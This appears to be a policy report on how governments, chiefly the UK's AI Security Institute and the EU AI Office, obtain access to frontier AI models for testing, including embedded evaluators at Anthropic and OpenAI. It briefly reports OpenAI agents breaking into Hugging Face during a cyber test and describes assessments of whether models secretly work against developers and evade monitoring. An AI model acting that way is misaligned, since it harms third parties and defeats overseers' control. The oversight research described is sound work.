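The US government had a reasonable argument for getting access first. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is most valuable to whoever has it first. If American agencies get it early, they can find and repair flaws in their own systems. Every other organisation that holds the model in the meantime adds to the risk of a leak, and a leaked version with its safeguards off would be especially dangerous. An American official could also point to UK AISI's incident in July, though American companies had similar accidents.

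Britain had also accepted at Bletchley that the country where a model is developed should take the leading part in testing it.

The wish to secure American systems first justifies only a temporary delay, but the White House published no deadline for its review and no standard for deciding when those systems were secure enough. It hadn't published its testing framework either, so British officials could not tell when a model would arrive. If the American institute was doing the review, the British testers, the best-funded in the world, were waiting for a body with a fraction of their budget and no permanent head.

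The American and British institutes showed in 2024 that they could test a model together before release. They could do so again, perhaps with the British working under American security rules. That would give the US government some control over leaks without using up the time before launch. American customers would benefit too, since British reports led OpenAI and Anthropic to repair safeguards in 2025.

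The British government made a similar, if vague, argument in public. "These risks do not stop at national borders", it said in answer to Politico's report, and officials played down the likely effect. Narayan's October speech contained a more practical reason for wanting early access. He said that frontier AI had helped find and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities across two government pilots, and that the government's central monitoring service now needed eight days to fix a weakness, down from 50. Two weeks' warning about a dangerous new model was of limited use when a fix took 50 days. Now officials could use that time to repair many flaws before attackers got the model, provided that someone had told them in time what to look for.

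### Depending on another government

The June order had already started an argument in Britain about dependence on American technology. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether reliance on American companies in health, education and security had become a critical weakness. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, described a plan to build strength in parts of the industry and so "bring to the table technologies that no one else can do without", but she did not directly address the security concern. The government said it was putting £1.6 billion into British AI, with £500 million going directly to companies and £1.1 billion to a plan for AI hardware.

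This money might reduce some kinds of dependence. A hospital that runs on a British model wouldn't lose its software if the US government told an American developer to cut off foreign users. But a British model would do little directly for UK AISI, which wants to test the newest American models and would still need American permission to do so. Lloyd's plan could help indirectly by giving Britain bargaining power. If American developers needed a British chip or component, the White House might hesitate to cut off British testers. Gaining that leverage would take years, and Lloyd did not name a product that would provide it.

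Sharinee Jagtiani of the German Marshall Fund, a research organisation, argued for "managed interdependence", in which countries accept that they rely on each other and reduce the risks. She observed that many countries came to depend on American technology when they could assume a basic level of trust. The European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act goes further. *Solicitors Journal* describes it as an attempt to stop foreign governments from deciding whether Europe has access to important AI.

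Dependence could also affect what British testers and ministers feel able to say. Andy Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" that helps countries agree on common rules for AI, a case he made in New York the week of Politico's report. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". If Britain needs the White House's approval to test American models, it has a reason not to push those rules too hard, and UK AISI has a reason to be careful about publishing findings that would embarrass Washington. There is no public evidence that either has held back. The British government kept pressing for international rules after October, and UK AISI kept publishing unflattering results about American models.

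Britain apparently regained access by lobbying. It had the best-funded institute of its kind, a prime minister who met Trump two days before the story broke, and a king who could bring the leading AI developers to a country house in Scotland. An Australian or South Korean minister would have to make the same case with fewer of these advantages and an institute whose tests American developers value less.

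## Other routes: shared findings, legal powers and resident evaluators

A government that can't lobby the White House as Britain did might seek test results from a friendly country's institute instead. Britain has signed several agreements for this kind of cooperation. But before a launch, a government mostly wants the model itself or a frank account of what testers found in it, and the agreements do little to provide either.

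### What institutes can pass on

The British and American governments signed a memorandum on AI safety testing in April 2024. Their institutes planned to develop tests together, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, which required no special access. They jointly tested unreleased models later that year. By then each institute had its own arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so the governments' memorandum probably helped them share the work more than it helped them get access to the models.

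An institute can share its findings more widely than it can share access to a model. In June 2024, UK AISI gave its US counterpart its results on the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two months before the US institute announced its own memorandum with Anthropic. Anthropic publicised the exchange, so the company had presumably agreed to it.

The later agreements are similar. The Australian Government says its May 2026 memorandum with Britain aims to share information on AI capabilities, risks and testing practice, and to support joint research. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the memorandum will "open the door to staff exchanges". Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership on 13 October 2026, the day after Narayan's speech about restored access. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security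 partnership* (2026), they will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods but are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The Canadian agreement usefully adds that the two governments will send sensitive reports through the channels of Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An institute that finds a way to get weapons advice from a model needs a secure way to tell its partners, and these countries already have one. But Japan and South Korea are outside the alliance, and Britain could hardly use the channels to get round an American restriction, since the United States is the alliance's most powerful member.

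Most of these countries also belong to a network of institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are developing common approaches to evaluation and documentation, which should make it easier for one institute to understand another's results.

Suppose UK AISI finds, ten days before a launch, that a model gives useful help with a pathogen, and a tester at the Australian institute asks what UK AISI has found. She can have the testing software, which UK AISI gives away, and probably a description of the method, though perhaps not the questions if they contain information about weapons. The result is harder to get because UK AISI probably received the model under a confidentiality agreement, and even a short summary would reveal that a launch was close. UK AISI can send the summary if the developer consents.

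She can't have the model, because only the developer can share it. UK AISI would put its own next test at risk by lending her its login. She could perhaps work on the model during a staff exchange in London, but the developer would probably want to approve her first. An American export order like the one in June would also end access for both her and her British colleagues.

Developers have a fair reason to resist automatic sharing. If ten institutes held the same unreleased model with its safeguards off, a thief could steal it by breaking into the least secure one.

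Cooperation therefore mainly helps new institutes by letting them learn in months what took UK AISI years. It also makes them depend on UK AISI's access to models, not just its skill. When Anthropic didn't give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1, the Australian and Canadian institutes also lost any chance of a second-hand warning from UK AISI.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union can require access whether or not a developer has signed an agreement. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and further duties on those that provide the most capable models, which the act calls models "with systemic risk". The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission's AI Office handles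 most of the enforcement.

If the AI Office suspected that a model on sale in Europe was better at cyber attacks than its developer had reported, it could take these steps:

1. It can require documents from the developer under Article 91, including technical documentation and reports on the model.
2. It can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards. This step is optional.
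3. After consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit, it can evaluate the model itself. It needs one of two grounds: the documents were not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or the office is investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the act's scientific panel.
4. The Commission can demand access to the model for that evaluation. It has to state its reasons, set a deadline and name the possible fines.
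5. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to comply with the act, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding.
6. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It first has to send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer.

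Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He says the ceiling is 1% for a company that refuses access, but Article 101 of the act, as adopted in 2024, also sets it at 3%.

The European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out the evaluation power, which covers access through an ordinary software connection "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, is much more specific. The Commission can ask for the weights, access to the computers that host the model, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and everything the developer's own employees can use. It can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do, so a tester could ask a sensitive question without the company seeing it.

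No public memorandum comes close to this. When the Commission appoints outside experts to do the testing, the regulation requires it to consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer during at least the previous 12 months. This protects the experts' independence, but it could count against some of the people who know frontier models best.

### Before release, or outside Europe

The AI Act does not require general-purpose models to be approved before launch. Farrell argues that the Act still gives the AI Office some oversight of unreleased models, because it applies from the early stages of training if the developer plans to sell the model in the EU. A developer could say that it hasn't yet decided where to sell the model. The Commission would then have to show otherwise, possibly within a few weeks of a launch elsewhere.

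The July regulation includes an emergency power that could matter more. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that a developer has broken the act, the Commission can keep the model off the European market before it opens formal proceedings. This would give a developer that wanted European customers a strong reason to give testers access, though the power doesn't itself provide that access.

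Models that a company uses only internally are a harder case. According to The Decoder, EU guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service in the EU, or affects the rights of people there. Suppose an American developer uses an unreleased model to write some of the code for a chatbot sold in Germany. The Commission could call the model essential to the chatbot, and the developer could reply that its engineers would have written the code anyway, only more slowly. If the model has no such connection with Europe, the act gives the Commission little basis for intervening, however dangerous the model is.

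### Mythos as a test of the law

Both limits applied to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Of the eight national cyber security agencies that Politico asked, only Germany's was even in talks with Anthropic. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put the model on the market. Even if it had, the Commission could not have enforced a demand for access until August.

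The Commission therefore had to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos. By May it had been trying for weeks "to no avail", according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, while OpenAI was voluntarily sharing a cyber model with the AI Office. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received Mythos "if needed" (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

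Late that month Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, and the two sides spent the summer negotiating terms. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that they had to agree on secure arrangements on the European side. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, they also discussed how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. The American export order interrupted everything from 12 to 30 June.

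By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and also had GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. This was less than six weeks after the Commission's powers began, and the approaching deadline may well have helped secure access. But Anthropic had made its offer more than two months before the deadline, and Regnier attributed the access to "constructive collaboration", not to a formal demand. OpenAI had cooperated even earlier, and Newman (2026) notes in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA already had the company's GPT-5.6-Cyber.

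ENISA also got less access than an evaluation under the act would provide. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the agency may use the model only for defence. That includes looking for flaws in European software, but doesn't obviously include measuring what an attacker could do with the model.

In June, CEPS (2026), a Brussels research institute, had described the EU as waiting for access in a queue that the United States could close overnight. The Commission's legal powers only partly address that criticism. If those powers had been in force in mid-June and the Commission had demanded access to Mythos 5, Anthropic would have had to break either European or American law. The Commission could have fined the company or banned the model from sale in Europe, but the model was already switched off there.

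The AI Office also needs people who can use the access it demands. Christoph describes the unit responsible for the most capable models as small, and cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to Farrell, the office hires its technology specialists on yearly contracts with a six-year limit. The Commission has put out a €9 million tender for outside evaluations. It is also working with ENISA and its own research centre to build a secure testing platform by the end of 2026. The platform might have shortened the summer's negotiations considerably if it had been ready.

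### Whether Britain should compel access

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the British government said it would seek legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models. By November 2026 it had not given UK AISI any power to demand access to models.

Ministers had seemed in no hurry to put the institute on a statutory footing. When Narayan gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked whether the government planned to do so. He replied that the institute's access to models before release was "unparalleled globally" and that he had "seen no reason" to change its design to improve that access, though he would keep the matter under review. He also said he had not seen any single analysis of the gaps in British law on AI. Seven months later the White House asked developers to hold models back from the institute, which made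 his case for keeping its design much less convincing.

A British law could require any developer that sells a model in the country to give UK AISI a version with reduced safeguards, say 20 working days before launch. The benefit would be to cover companies such as Meta and xAI, which have not publicly confirmed giving UK AISI early access.

Opponents of legal powers can argue that the institute would lose companies' goodwill. The joint work of 2025 relied on companies volunteering details of their safeguards' weak points. A law can require a company to deliver a model by a set date, but it can't easily make an engineer mention the part of a filter that worries her. If her employer could be fined for what the testers find, its lawyers might tell her to answer only the questions the testers ask.

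This is a good argument against careless drafting, but I doubt it defeats the idea.

Banks have to let their supervisors in, and they still talk to them every day. A law could also penalize companies only for refusing access, so that they would have no reason to hide weaknesses from the testers. The government could use its power to compel access only when a developer stops cooperating.

A developer could also respond by launching late in Britain, or not at all. British customers would then go without the product, and UK AISI would still not have the model. This risk is greater for Britain than for the EU because Britain's market is smaller. But a few weeks of testing would cost a large company much less than giving up its British customers, and most of the leading American developers have accepted stricter terms in Europe. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code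 of practice that accompanies the AI Act, though Meta did not.

The objection about foreign companies is harder to answer. A British court could fine a local subsidiary or stop sales, but it couldn't seize a model from a data centre in Virginia. The US government might also treat the law as an attack on its companies, when Britain wants a technology deal with Washington. If the two governments made conflicting demands, a developer would probably obey the White House and pay the British fine.

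### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. The usual term is "embedded evaluators".

Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, argued for resident evaluators in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Like UK AISI's directors, Apollo worries about what a model does inside the company before outsiders test it. Testers who see only the final checkpoint also can't tell whether the company's monitoring covers all its uses of the model, or how staff react to a warning. Apollo's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber security test. Apollo argues that the problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders normally test.

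#### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

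The arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is stronger. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish without prior approval, subject to redactions in areas such as customer data and model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-level system in which only METR is at the top level so far. The biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, at the lowest level, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

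Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence about the company's models is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so Anthropic wants evaluators to see it and report their conclusions.

Readers have to take much of METR's first report on trust. METR published the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. It covers how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the limited categories in the October accounts. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings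 depended on the redacted material.

#### OpenAI's pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they evaluate the company's safeguards and monitoring, and the alignment of its models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, they can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to researchers.

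The terms differ a good deal between the four:

| Assessor | Subject | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold some information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of its models | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such an assessment |
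| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The most detailed published terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, Transluce's staff were due to have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to read the models' full written reasoning. Transluce accepts no payment. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it can't publish any results about the internal-only models.

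Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that a company shouldn't have the final say on so much of an investigation into itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI was admitting credible researchers without being forced to, but concluded that the pilots fell short of what Sam Altman had promised on 12 September. Both points seem right. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled its details.

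#### What foreign governments receive

No foreign government is publicly known to receive the full findings from either company. Transluce will give its unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and its published terms don't name any government as a recipient. UK AISI can read the public version once it is released.

Embedded evaluators can reach the internal models that British testers mostly miss, but without a further agreement the British government learns only what the company allows the evaluators to publish. A future memorandum could provide for UK AISI to receive a confidential copy of each full report. This might be easier to obtain than early access, because the developer would not have to supply another model or prepare for another group of testers.

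Resident evaluators, like the institutes, depend on the developer and the US government for access. A developer can end a voluntary pilot, and a US order like the one in June would shut out any evaluator who is a foreign national. Nonprofits also generally lack the classified knowledge of weapons that government testers can use.

### Relying less on early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who wrote in a personal capacity, draw a different lesson from the events of September. They think UK AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted and should build up work that doesn't depend on it.

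Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose, among other things, that the institute support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for customers and governments. The institute's free testing software, Inspect, could become the industry's standard tool. The institute could also help define what a firm must be able to do before it tests AI for critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service could certify the firms that qualify. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite government figures of 12,500 jobs in the sector today and a possible value of nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They accept that ministers would have to widen the institute's remit.

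They also want it to lead research in two neglected areas, verification and ways to identify AI agents and trace what they have done. It could work on the second with ARIA, Britain's agency for ambitious research. The Medicare intrusion suggests why tracing would be useful, since Australia had to learn about that agent from OpenAI. Neither project requires access to an unreleased model.

The proposal looks weaker given what early access has provided. UK AISI had results on Mythos Preview in time for the government's warning to business leaders that April. Standards and certificates could not have produced those results. Testing after release was not possible, because Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public.

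Other benefits, such as those of the joint work in 2025, depended more on the depth of access than on its timing. If OpenAI had given the British testers the same inside view of its safeguards, but only from launch day, they could have found many of the same weaknesses, though attackers would have had the product during the testing. UK AISI could therefore accept losing some early tests if it got the same deep access soon after launch. It would lose much more if it had to rely on ordinary accounts.

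Assurance firms would want UK AISI's advice partly because its staff have tested models that few others have seen. Some of those staff joined for the chance to do that testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the staff and suggest that moving away from pre-release tests would free up capacity, but the institute could end up with less capacity if its best testers left for METR or Apollo as a result.

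The research and the assurance work are a good fallback for when access fails again. But the government would have to be careful how it presented this work, because announcing that UK AISI could manage without early models would give developers less reason to supply them and the White House less reason to allow it.
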